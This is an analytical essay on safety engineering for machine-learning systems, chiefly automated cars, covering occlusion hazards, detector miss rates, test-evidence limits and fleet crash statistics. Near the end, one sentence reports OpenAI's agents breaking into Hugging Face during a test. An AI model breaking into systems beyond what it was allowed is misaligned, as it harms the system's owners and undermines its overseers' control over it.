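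The four studies also give every event the same weight, no matter how badly anyone was hurt. In Google's review, an outage that delays a new advertising model by an hour counts as much as one that lasts for days. Three of the studies cover services whose failures mostly cause delays and financial losses. The detailed cases can't supply the missing weights, because investigators chose them because they involved a death, a scandal or many angry customers.

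Some conclusions hold despite these problems. Banerjee and colleagues assigned many doubtful cases to machine learning and still attributed a third of disengagements to hardware and ordinary software, so even a company with excellent models would have had many conventional failures to prevent. Google's reliability engineers, who might be expected to look for faults in the infrastructure, still found that about a third of their outages were related to machine learning. There is good evidence that most serious incidents that engineers notice and explain in large online services begin outside the trained parameters. There is no comparable evidence about injuries, so it is not established whether most AI failures in cars or medical devices are system failures.

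Better records would list every contributing cause, not just one, and note which of them a different component could have removed. The Board's report on Tempe contains enough detail for this, but California's standard disengagement reports usually don't. Regulators could ask companies for three facts they already need to repair their cars: whether a trained component produced the wrong output, whether the requirements covered the situation, and whether the remedy involved retraining, new code or a change in operation.

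## One hazard traced from the street to the training data

Engineers can ask before a crash whether the requirements cover a situation and whether a trained component could get it wrong. Nolte and colleagues ask both questions about a hypothetical automated car approaching a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step into the road between two of them. Their analysis starts with what people want from the car and ends with a requirement on its training data.

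| Step | Result in the parked-car case | Would it differ if people wrote all the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder need | The car obeys traffic law and causes less risk than human drivers do in comparable conditions | No |
| Scenario | A pedestrian steps out between parked vehicles on a straight town street with one lane in each direction | No |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car follows its lane too fast to stop in time | No |
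| Safety goal | Prevent collisions with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists | No |
| Insufficiency of specification | Nobody specified that the street has hidden areas that may contain people | No |
| Required competence | The car responds to vulnerable road users whom it can't yet see | No |
| Dataset requirement | The training data contain labelled hidden areas | Yes, because there would be no training data |

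In ISO 21448 terms, the triggering condition is a pedestrian in a hidden area. The risk is inherited from conventional engineering up to and including the definition of the required competence, because programmers who never thought about hidden areas would also have let the car drive past them at full speed. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes failures of this kind in a similar example, a learned pedestrian detector connected to a rule-based brake controller. It treats them as mismatches between what stakeholders expect, what engineers assume about the street and what the car does.

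In the table, the stakeholders ask for less risk than human drivers cause, which allows some collisions, but the safety goal allows none. Somebody therefore has to decide which collisions the car must be able to avoid, and that depends first on its speed.

### How fast the car may drive past a gap

Suppose the pedestrian becomes visible 15 metres ahead and stays in the car's path, the brakes take effect after half a second, and the car then decelerates at 8 metres per second squared. The car's stopping distance is the distance it covers during the delay plus its braking distance, or *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its initial speed, *t* the delay and *a* the deceleration.

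From 50 km/h, the car needs 6.9 + 12.1 = 19.0 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. From 30 km/h, it needs 4.2 + 4.3 = 8.5 metres and stops in time. The highest speed that avoids a collision within a distance *s* is

*v* = √(*t*²*a*² + 2*as*) − *ta* = √(16 + 240) − 4 = 12 metres per second,

or about 43 km/h. The formula comes from Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, the study from which Nolte and colleagues take the scenario.

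A detector that never misses anyone doesn't help above 43 km/h, because the calculation already assumes that the car recognises the pedestrian at once. If the brakes need 0.3 of the 0.5 seconds, even cutting recognition time to zero would raise the limit only to about 48 km/h. The speed rule is therefore a requirement on the whole system, and a company can't meet it by training a better network.

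The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Graubohm and colleagues use a delay of one second and a deceleration of 6.5 metres per second squared, which would lower the limit for a pedestrian 15 metres ahead to 32 km/h. They note that the achievable deceleration in winter can be less than 1 metre per second squared. With a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared and the half-second delay, the limit is 18 km/h. If the road is dry but the pedestrian appears only 5 metres ahead, the limit is 21 km/h.

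Graubohm and colleagues also simulated a car that recalculates its speed limit continuously as it approaches a hidden area. On a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit, it had to pass three parked recreational vehicles with about 33 centimetres to spare. They assumed a pedestrian might walk out at 1.6 metres per second. The car slowed to less than walking pace at each vehicle and took 29.1 seconds to cover a stretch that otherwise took 16.8 seconds. With extremely pessimistic assumptions, it took 76 seconds.

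Graubohm and colleagues conclude that cars driving like this would probably hold up traffic unacceptably. Keeping further from the parked vehicles where there is room would help, as would changing the street. Otherwise the public would have to accept that some of these collisions will still happen. The researchers don't think developers should make this decision alone, and their simulation supports that view, because no technical fact determines how much delay is worth one avoided collision.

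Existing rules offer little guidance. In a standard European test of emergency braking, a child-sized dummy emerges from behind a parked vehicle at 5 km/h, though young children can run twice as fast. The test measures how well the car reacts but not whether it slowed down beforehand. A 2022 EU regulation requires automated cars to slow by at least 20 km/h before they hit a pedestrian who emerges from a hidden area. Graubohm and colleagues consider this physically impossible in some cases. In others it is too lenient for the safety goal, since a car that brakes from 50 to 29 km/h meets the requirement and still hits the pedestrian.

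### Where the detector's errors start to matter

At 30 km/h, the car needs 4.3 metres to brake and covers another 2.5 metres in the 0.3 seconds before the brakes take effect. That leaves 8.2 metres, or about 0.98 seconds, for the detector to find the pedestrian. At ten images a second, it receives at least nine images in that time.

Suppose the detector misses a visible pedestrian in 10% of images and the car brakes as soon as it detects her once. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing her in all nine images is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. But a detector with the same overall miss rate per image could miss one pedestrian in a thousand every time she appears. The probability of missing a pedestrian in all nine images would then be at least one in a thousand, a million times higher.

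The table repeats the calculation for other speeds, with the same assumed distance, brakes and detector.

| Speed | Time left to detect the pedestrian | Images | Chance of missing her in all images, if misses are independent | The same chance, if one pedestrian in 1,000 is missed in every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | None | None | The car can't stop in time | The car can't stop in time |
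| 43 km/h | 0.2 s | 2 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 90 |
| 40 km/h | 0.36 s | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 500 |
| 30 km/h | 0.98 s | 9 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 km/h | 2.05 s | 20 | 1 in 10²⁰ | About 1 in 1,000 |

Slowing from 43 to 30 km/h is a conventional measure that compensates for a mediocre detector, as long as its misses are scattered. Slowing further to 20 km/h does almost nothing to help with persistent misses. Reducing those is the AI-specific part of the problem, and it begins with finding out which pedestrians the detector always misses and why.

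In a review of pedestrian safety rules, *PCICF* (2025) cites an example from ISO 21448 in which a detection algorithm ignores a skateboarder who moves faster than the pedestrians in its training data. Eight more images of the same skateboarder won't help, because he is moving too fast in all of them. A hand-written rule that discards anything faster than a walking person would have the same effect, but a reviewer could spot the rule.

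Developers can look for such gaps by checking the variety of people in their data. According to *PCICF*, ISO/PAS 8800 mentions size, age and pose. For the parked-car case, developers might add children shorter than a car bonnet and people whose legs are hidden. A dataset could still vary in all these respects and contain nobody on a skateboard, so the list of what to check has to come from an analysis of who uses the street.

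The requirement for labelled hidden areas concerns another task, recognising the gap between the vehicles before anyone steps out of it. Nolte and colleagues assume that trained models handle both perception and decision making. If a network fails to recognise the gap, the car may pass it at 50 km/h, which could cause the collision that the speed rule should have prevented.

Engineers could avoid this AI-specific risk by designing the car differently. Graubohm and colleagues calculate the hidden area from the position of the parked vehicle and the sensor's line of sight, which doesn't require a network trained to recognise gaps. More crudely, the car could drive slowly on every street that has a parking lane on the map. With either design, developers may not need the labels for this purpose, so they have to choose the design before they can know what the dataset must contain.

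### From a safety goal to a pass mark

Developers also need to know how many pedestrians the detector can acceptably miss. Suppose the public would accept one collision of this kind per 100 million kilometres, and pedestrians step out 15 metres ahead of the car once every 100,000 kilometres. The car can then fail in at most one encounter in 1,000, which is roughly its failure rate at 30 km/h with the detector that has persistent misses. If pedestrians step out once every 10,000 kilometres, the limit is one encounter in 10,000, and the car with the same detector fails about ten times too often.

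The pass mark therefore depends on facts that nobody can learn by testing the network, including how often people step out, how fast the car drives and how well it brakes. Graubohm and colleagues point out that engineers would need to know how often such encounters occur in the operational design domain to calculate the remaining risk.

As Nolte and colleagues note, ISO/PAS 8800 starts from finished system requirements and provides no method for this step. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how engineers are meant to break down the vehicle's safety requirements and allocate some of them to the AI system. The engineers also need to learn whether the AI system can meet its share, so that they can revise the safety concept if it can't. The paper's example is a model that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. Unlike that model, a pedestrian detector needs complex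 sensors, and its performance changes with the street, the light and the people in view.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) find in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that this handover doesn't work for a Level 3 car, which drives itself in limited conditions while the driver looks away. The paper describes the safety framework for BMW's first such system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. When a driver supervises the car, engineers can set a modest target for the whole vehicle and test it on the road, because the driver will catch many errors. Without that supervision, the perception system has to meet much stricter targets, and Werling and colleagues consider ISO 21448 vague about how to derive them.

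Werling and colleagues' approach is to estimate how unreliable each part is, simulate the whole car with those estimates and revise the design if the risk is too high. In a simplified example, three sensors each encounter 1,000 pedestrians; one misses none, another misses one and the third misses two. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian. They calculate that it would fail to brake about once in 90,000 encounters. For this first estimate, they assume that the sensors' misses are independent, which was not true of the camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues tested.

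Werling and colleagues found that their statistical methods largely work whether or not a component uses machine learning, although developers of trained components have to take extra care over problems such as overfitting. This supports Nolte and colleagues' view that the difficulty of setting pass marks doesn't depend on how engineers build the system.

In April 2024, safety and machine-learning experts discussed the same gap at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science research. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, reports that the participants considered a "safety metric for ML" a contradiction, because safety is a property of the whole system. Developers can measure only how well a component performs. The participants wanted a systematic way to break system safety measures down into performance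 measures for the component, and then combine the results into a judgement about the system. They also wanted developers to tie each measure to a specific requirement instead of to the component in general.

The participants also saw a need for research on how to translate safety requirements into properties of networks and datasets. They thought using AI for individual parts shouldn't radically change system safety engineering, but that engineers would have to apply existing processes more rigorously and develop new methods for linking safety requirements to data. Troubitsyna and colleagues summarised expert discussions, so their report is good evidence that practitioners lacked such methods in 2024, but it doesn't show that none are possible.

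### A derivation from aviation

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) tries to translate system safety requirements into requirements for the model, using a system that warns pilots when their aircraft taxis towards a No Entry sign. Aviation engineers normally set numerical safety targets only for hardware, but Pai also gives the trained component a permitted probability of failure.

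Under the safety analysis, the component may fail to confirm a sign in at most two of every 10,000 taxi operations. The network gets 12 images of each sign, and the component confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. Pai treats the images as independent and calculates that the network would reach the safety limit if it missed the sign in about 12.4% of images. The network is therefore required to miss the sign in at most 10% of images. At that rate, the chance of seven or more misses in 12 images is about one in 20,000, a quarter of the limit.

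But the persistent misses from the parked-car calculation would also defeat this requirement. If the network misses one sign in 1,000 in every image of that sign, the component fails at least ten times in 10,000 operations, five times the limit, although the miss rate per image can still be 10%. Pai acknowledges that successive images of one sign aren't independent. In Pai's view, engineers may assume independence to set the requirements but not to verify that the network meets them.

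The restriction is reasonable, but it means a 10% miss rate can't be the only pass mark. Testers also have to count whole approaches in which the component failed to confirm the sign, which they can do because Pai sets a separate requirement for the whole taxi operation. Developers could apply the same check to the parked-car case by counting the pedestrians the detector didn't find in time, as well as the images in which it missed them.

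### A traffic-sign detector for British roads

BSI's worked example of ISO/PAS 8800, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), covers a network that finds road signs. It starts with a limit on how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, but leaves the number open. The system engineers then derive requirements for the network, taking into account the car's speed, its brakes and the number of images it receives. The network must find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of images and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position. A third requirement limits false detections, because needless braking can cause rear-end collisions.

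For training and testing, developers combine these requirements in one score, the mean average precision. It reflects how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct and how accurately it locates the signs. The network must score at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare and when signs are damaged or partly covered. The data requirements follow from this target. For example, the dataset must represent each viable combination of these conditions.

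Each step loses some information. A network that misses each stop sign in one image out of 20 finds signs in 95% of images, and so does a network that misses one sign out of 20 in every image. If the car passes 40 stop signs in 1,000 miles, the second network will miss two of them completely. A combined score can also improve while the network misses more signs, if it locates the others more accurately. Hawkins asks developers to justify the claim that the threshold of 0.90 satisfies the three original requirements, and the whole safety argument for the network depends on that justification.

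The developers in Hawkins' example use about 52,000 images from German roads for a car that will drive in the United Kingdom. They remove signs that don't apply in the UK, compare the cameras and add artificial rain because the dataset contains too little rain. They also need to check the effect of driving side, since Germans drive on the right and many signs will be on the other side of the image. An engineer can spot this difference by comparing the two countries' roads, without knowing how the network works, but someone has to test the network to find out whether the difference affects it.

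Hawkins sets aside hardware failures and systematic faults in the computer that runs the network, assuming that others deal with them. This keeps the example clear, but in a real car these faults interact with the network's errors. Suppose a software fault drops every second image in the parked-car case at 30 km/h. The detector may then have only four chances to find the pedestrian instead of nine, and the probability of missing her every time rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴, even if the misses are independent. The same network would no longer be good enough, despite having passed its own tests.

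### A perception component without a safety integrity level

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (February 2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, engineers at Qualcomm, describe a case in which a conventional rating could lead a company to skip the safety analysis of a trained component. The case involves a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception component checks whether the car is on a suitable road, but it may mistake a similar road next to the motorway for the motorway itself. The system then offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car may leave its lane and hit something.

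ISO 26262 rates a hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises and how well the driver can control it. Abbaspour and colleagues expect severe injuries in this case, but they rate the situation as unlikely and normally controllable. The hazard is therefore rated "QM", for quality management, and the function gets none of the integrity levels from A to D. Under ISO 21448, however, the same severity and controllability ratings call for an assessment of the remaining risk. They argue that engineers who take "QM" to mean "harmless" will miss the hazard.

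They are right about the rating, but the hazard is only partly specific to AI. A hand-written program that relied on satellite positioning could also confuse two parallel roads. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so its rating was not meant to show that a working function is safe. Engineers who begin with a single analysis of the car's behaviour, as Nolte and colleagues recommend, would find the hazard before deciding which standard applies to its causes.

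Abbaspour and colleagues then derive illustrative requirements for the component. It must classify at least 99% of cases correctly and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also calculate its confidence at least five times a second, and the car must alert the driver and slow down if that confidence falls below 0.80. At five outputs a second, the component would produce 180,000 outputs in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong. The accuracy figure and the limit of one error therefore can't both refer to individual outputs. Testers would need a definition of a single classification before they could use these requirements.

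The paper proposes a feedback loop to close the gap between the component and the system. Developers test the component in many situations, estimate the risk for the whole car and compare it with a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they tighten the requirements, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85.

Developers using the loop still need to know how often an error by the component leads to harm. At 100 km/h, one false classification every ten hours is one every 1,000 kilometres. To meet the target, no more than one in 1,000 of these false classifications may end in an undesired event. Whether the car achieves this depends on how often motorways run beside similar roads and how quickly drivers notice that something is wrong. Developers would need road data and studies of drivers to find out, because tests of the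 perception component don't measure either factor.

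## Whether engineering rigour is necessary or test evidence could replace it

Abbaspour and colleagues allow their perception component one false classification in ten hours, and testers can check a figure like that within weeks. A limit on fatal accidents is much harder to check because it may allow only one in many millions of hours. Engineers usually make up for the missing test evidence by documenting how they specified, designed and reviewed the system. Nolte and colleagues call this kind of rigour a necessary condition for safe AI-based systems. A company with a large fleet might answer that it doesn't need such documentation if its cars measurably hurt fewer people than human drivers do.

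### Three readings of "necessary"

The claim could mean any of the following:

- No system can be safe unless its developers worked rigorously.
- Nobody can show that a system is safe unless its developers worked rigorously.
- A system is unlikely to be safe unless its developers worked rigorously.

A system can be safe without rigorous engineering. Suppose two teams produce identical software, one by tracing every requirement and the other by luck. Their cars will behave identically on the same street, so they are equally safe that day. The lucky team will have problems later, when the street or a sensor changes and nobody knows which assumptions the software relied on.

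Koopman (2024) avoids this counterexample by defining an acceptable system as one that "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case". By that definition, the lucky car is unacceptable even if it never hurts anyone. The rule is sensible for a regulator who must decide before the cars have a safety record, but it supports only the claim about showing that a system is safe. The same is true of Nolte and colleagues' argument, which mentions "building" safe systems but concerns assurance, defined as grounds for justified confidence in a claim.

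The claim that systems are unlikely to be safe without rigour needs evidence about what developers do. In a LinkedIn post, Koopman explains that good engineers object to requirements that seem ambiguous or likely to cause harm. Training automates the detailed design, so no engineer is in a position to object, and testers only find out "how it turned out". The histories of the 737 MAX and the Uber crash also support the claim about rigour. But investigators study projects that ended in accidents, and nobody has counted how many careless projects avoided them.

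### How much failure-free testing can prove

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of testing ordinary software, long before cars used deep networks: *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, and *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini.

Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is

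P(no failures) = e^(−λ*T*).

If a test of length *T* produces no failures, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate λ above about 3/*T*. At higher rates, the chance of a test without failures, e^(−λ*T*), would be less than 5%. Setting e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05 gives λ*T* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.

Civil aviation requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour from its most critical systems. Engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show this by testing alone. That would take about 342,000 years with one copy of the system running continuously, or 342 years with a thousand copies.

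Bloomfield and Rushby give a figure of about 115,000 years, or roughly a billion hours, because they ask a different question. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who sees a system run for *T* hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should put its chance of surviving another *t* hours at *T*/(*T* + *t*). After a billion hours without failure, the chance of surviving a second billion is only one in two.

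Fixing bugs as testing finds them doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Extrapolating the trend to a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause them. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

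Slow systems are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could confirm the same target in about 16 months. A daily delivery planner might qualify, provided another program can check its answers. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the simulator and the program that judges the results then matter more. In such cases, test evidence can replace much of the other evidence, but building a trustworthy simulator also takes rigour.

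The 3/*T* limit would also apply to a car with conventional software that people had written line by line. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, recommends probabilistic testing but also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Trained components change what other evidence is available. Winther and Fredriksen apply the 1993 results to AI and conclude that developers of a safety-critical model must either know or control its inner workings, or manage safety outside the model.

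### What rigour adds to a test

In Koopman's Bayesian argument, rigour gives engineers a justified belief before testing begins. Suppose a car's software has a dangerous-failure rate of either 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁵ per hour, and it runs for 100,000 hours without such a failure. Software with the better rate would do this 99.9% of the time, and software with the worse rate 36.8% of the time. If *p* is the engineers' confidence in the better rate before the test, their confidence afterwards is

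*p* × 0.999 / [*p* × 0.999 + (1 − *p*) × 0.368].

The table gives the results, together with those for a worse rate of 10⁻⁷.

| Confidence in the better rate before the test | After the test, if the worse rate is 10⁻⁵ | After the test, if the worse rate is 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 50.2% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 99.01% |

If the worse rate is 10⁻⁵, more testing can compensate for low initial confidence. A team that starts with 50% confidence would reach 99.6% after about 560,000 hours without a failure, which a large fleet can drive in a month or so. If the worse rate is 10⁻⁷, the 100,000 hours barely change the engineers' confidence. A safety argument for a more demanding target therefore depends more on what engineers knew before the test.

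Bloomfield and Rushby use a more cautious version of this reasoning, called conservative Bayesian inference. If engineers are 95% confident that a system contains no relevant faults, *n* failure-free hours make another 10*n* likely. A company that wants confidence in its first 100,000 hours of service therefore needs about 10,000 hours of failure-free testing, and it can use each year's experience to support confidence in the next year. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) apply such inference to automated cars and find that prior knowledge can bring substantial advantages if the car's design allows strong expectations of safety before road testing.

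Koopman's slogan that machine learning "breaks the Vee" is therefore mainly about how engineers can justify a high value of *p*. Koopman and Wagner write in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that the requirements and high-level design of an autonomous system are implicit in its training data, so reviewers have less to examine. They add that nondeterministic algorithms make tests impossible to repeat exactly. The National Academies are less pessimistic about the V-shaped process, and their report covers each phase of it for components with machine learning.

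Engineers need evidence to justify a prior of 99%, whether or not the system uses AI. Littlewood and Strigini consider a company whose development method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects. If we assume no other knowledge of the method, the probability that the next project also succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That is 92% after ten successes, and the company would need 98 successes in a row to reach 99%. They consider even this optimistic, since no two projects are exactly alike. Rigour therefore strengthens the argument only to the extent that there is evidence that the rigorous methods work.

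### When the software or the streets change

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Chambers (2025) objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that complex systems never stay the same. In his view, changing one line of code or one parameter in a neural network invalidates every safety claim based on operating hours.

Suppose a company runs 2,000 cars for ten hours a day and releases a retrained network every month. Each version drives 600,000 hours, or 18 million miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. Even if no version kills anyone, the upper limit for each, 3/*T*, is about 170 fatal crashes per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate for American drivers at a little over 10. If the count starts again with every release, the limit will never get closer to the human rate, no matter how many years the company operates.

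A company can count some of the old version's hours if it has good reason to believe that the new version is no worse, so Chambers goes too far if he means that those hours become worthless. But that belief has to come from regression tests, an analysis of what changed and a record of the old version's assumptions, which are all part of engineering rigour. Even then, Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can reduce reliability by any amount. They see no way to become highly confident that it hasn't except to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

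Frequent updates may still make the cars safer. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults improves long-run safety under plausible assumptions, even when some repairs are imperfect. A company's cars could therefore keep getting safer without any one version accumulating enough hours to prove it.

Driving conditions also change. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, criticises models that use one accident rate for all driving. He estimates a separate rate for each set of conditions and weights it by how often the car meets them. Suppose engineers estimate one accident per million miles on dry roads and one per 20,000 miles in snow, where they have tested little. If 1% of the miles are in snow, the overall estimate is about 1.5 accidents per million miles. After a winter without accidents, both estimated rates fall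 by a fifth. But the fleet has also moved north, and 5% of its miles are now in snow, so the overall estimate rises to about 2.8 accidents per million miles.

Popov found the same effect in his model and noted that counting only total miles and accidents would not reveal it. He also found that, in a case without accidents, conservative Bayesian inference could give slightly more optimistic predictions than his model.

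### Fleets with measured crash rates

Fleet statistics are the best evidence against the view that only rigour can establish safety. Popov cites a 2025 study in which Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with airbag deployments and with suspected serious injuries. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent, and no type of crash was significantly more frequent. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, but the crash data came from reports the company must file with the federal regulator.

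In his talk *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2024), Koopman said that operating for millions of miles "does not come close to proving safety". That now seems too strong for the common kinds of injury, because the crashes that cause them happen often enough for tens of millions of miles to reveal a large difference in their rate, whatever components the cars use and however the company developed them.

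Fatal crashes are too rare for 56.7 million miles to show that a fleet has no more of them than human drivers. Human drivers would have about 0.6 over that distance, so a fleet with none could be lucky. Its 3/*T* limit is about 53 fatal crashes per billion miles, five times the human rate. A fleet needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show it is no worse than human drivers, and 3 billion to show it is ten times better. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who considered even a tenfold improvement "nowhere near good enough" for the public.

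It is reasonable to expect a fleet with far fewer serious injuries to have fewer deaths too, if both result from the same kinds of crash. This is less reasonable for rare situations in which an automated car fails and a person wouldn't, such as driving on with a pedestrian underneath. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* argues that companies use the term "edge case" to deflect attention from embarrassing incidents. It calls for both an operational and an engineering response whenever a car encounters an edge case.

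The choice of human benchmark matters too. Koopman (2024) points out that a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times safer than a 16-year-old and that deaths per mile vary by a factor of 3.4 between American states. The average car is about 12 years old, while new cars have active safety features. A fleet of new robotaxis could therefore beat the average driver and still do worse than a sober 60-year-old in a new car. Kusano and colleagues partly addressed this by matching roads and locations. A fleet could also halve total injuries while injuring more pedestrians, which an average would not show.

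The most serious objection is that a company gets fleet statistics only after exposing the public to its cars. If a fleet's true rate were 30 fatal crashes per billion miles, three times the human rate, it would average nine in 300 million miles, six more than human drivers would. The company would very probably learn from those deaths that its cars were dangerous.

The decision about whether to remove the drivers therefore has to come before the statistics exist. Koopman (2021) reports that Waymo had driven 6 million test miles and 65,000 deployed miles. Even with no deaths, 6 million miles would put the upper limit on the fatal crash rate at about 50 times the human rate, so mileage alone could not have justified driverless operation at that point. Waymo's later record is good evidence about Waymo's cars, but it doesn't show how a company would do if it skipped the earlier engineering and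 relied on the statistics to reveal problems.

Bloomfield and Rushby's plan to build confidence year by year has a related weakness. They accept Koopman's criticism that it exposes early users to greater risk, but argue that the estimated risk is tolerable from the start and falls with experience. Koopman accepts the plan too, if it starts from justified prior confidence. Without that confidence, nobody could say that the initial risk was tolerable.

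### Driving learned end to end

Some developers no longer divide the driving task into the parts that conventional requirements assume. In an end-to-end system, a single network, trained largely on recordings of driving, turns camera images into a path or steering commands. Tesla stated in the release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software that such a network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets.

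The case for an end-to-end network is that people are bad at choosing the intermediate steps. In the Uber crash, the connection engineers had designed between classification and prediction discarded the pedestrian's earlier movements. An end-to-end network has no such hand-written connection to get wrong. Its developers can argue that only the car's driving matters, so that is all they should specify and measure.

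An end-to-end network gives engineers fewer places to collect evidence. Testers can use stored pictures to check whether the network in Hawkins' example finds enough stop signs. An end-to-end network may not report stop signs at all, so testers would have to check whether the whole car stops, either on a road or in a simulator that responds to its driving. Each of those tests costs more than checking another picture. So engineers begin with a weaker prior and also collect test evidence more slowly.

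But most of Nolte and colleagues' analysis still applies to end-to-end driving. The car still has to slow down for a gap between parked vehicles, and engineers can still define where it may drive, list the hazards and monitor it in service. Only the requirement for labelled hidden areas no longer has an obvious place, because a developer may train the network without such labels. End-to-end driving is therefore a reason not to define rigour as requiring a particular breakdown into components, but it doesn't show that developers can do without an analysis of the street.

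### General-purpose models without a fixed use

AI companies release general-purpose models to the public without knowing what people will use them for. They test the models, watch what happens and release improved versions. Supporters of this practice can point out that most uses don't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as 10⁻⁹. If one seriously bad answer in 1,000 requests is acceptable for a writing assistant, 3,000 representative requests without one are enough evidence. Koopman concedes that developers can get "the first few 'nines'" of reliability by brute force, though not all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept some learning by doing for new technologies where people can tolerate failures and recover from them.

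It is difficult to make test evidence representative of real use. Popov regards the operational profile, meaning how often a system meets each kind of condition, as fundamental to any assessment of reliability. He considers it feasible to justify a safety claim for one defined domain, but impossible to justify one for all conditions for nearly all automated cars. A general-purpose model has no fixed profile. Suppose that it makes one serious mistake per 10,000 requests for help with letters and one per 100 requests about drug doses. Its overall rate then depends mostly on the share of requests that are about doses, and a hospital where staff often ask about them will have a far higher rate than the public average.

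A hospital could define how it will use the model and test it for that use, which would bring back a good part of conventional engineering. The supplier can't do this for every customer. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that learning from failures also doesn't suit irreversible harms. Collecting the evidence can itself be dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

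### The charge that process compliance is not safety

Some of the strongest criticism of conventional practice comes from people who think testing is insufficient. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini review two decades in which standards such as IEC 61508 prescribed stricter practices for more critical software. They call this reasonable in principle, but say that good practice doesn't guarantee an ultra-reliable system and that there is little hard evidence of how much the practices help. They find it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still couldn't agree on what reliability they could claim after following it.

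They had also described the approach of DO-178B, an aviation software standard, in a way that some readers called a caricature. They said regulators demand a very low failure probability, accept that nobody can prove it, and then certify the software by some other, insufficient method. Meanwhile the targets became stricter, from a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station to 10⁻⁹ for the one planned for a later British reactor design.

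The claim that systems are unlikely to be safe without rigour is weaker because researchers haven't collected the figures that would establish it. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that airliners do get certified and that their safety record justifies the confidence. That impressive record also reflects prompt reporting of incidents, independent investigation and the power to ground a fleet, so it doesn't show how much the development process contributed. An AI company that adopted aviation's paperwork without its investigations would be adopting the practice with weaker evidence behind it.

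Littlewood and Strigini want developers to state how confident they are in each claim, collect evidence on which methods work and design systems so that good evidence is easier to obtain. They warn against compliance schemes that give companies little incentive to learn, but they do not conclude that developers should drop rigour and rely on test results. Their recommendations require more rigour than compliance does, since a developer could satisfy every clause of a standard without finding out why its detector misses crouching people.

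### Why rigour may still not be enough

Rigour is necessary for showing that a system meets a very demanding target, at least for complex systems that respond to the world in real time, but it may not be enough. A good development record combined with a long failure-free test is stronger evidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini expected the combination to fall short of the strictest targets, often by several orders of magnitude. They were writing about conventional software, whose code people could read.

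Engineers can sometimes accept a higher failure rate from the model. If a guard stops 999 of every 1,000 dangerous commands, for example, a model failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour is enough to reach 10⁻⁹ overall, and 3 million failure-free hours would support the 10⁻⁶ figure. The engineers then have to show that the guard stops that proportion of dangerous commands.

Where no such design exists, a rigorous analysis may show that nobody can justify the claim. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a company and its regulators can then deploy the system with limited confidence that it meets its safety requirements, not deploy it, or set a less strict requirement for the first years of operation. The company and regulators should present this last choice to the public as a decision about acceptable risk, not as something the technical evidence has settled.
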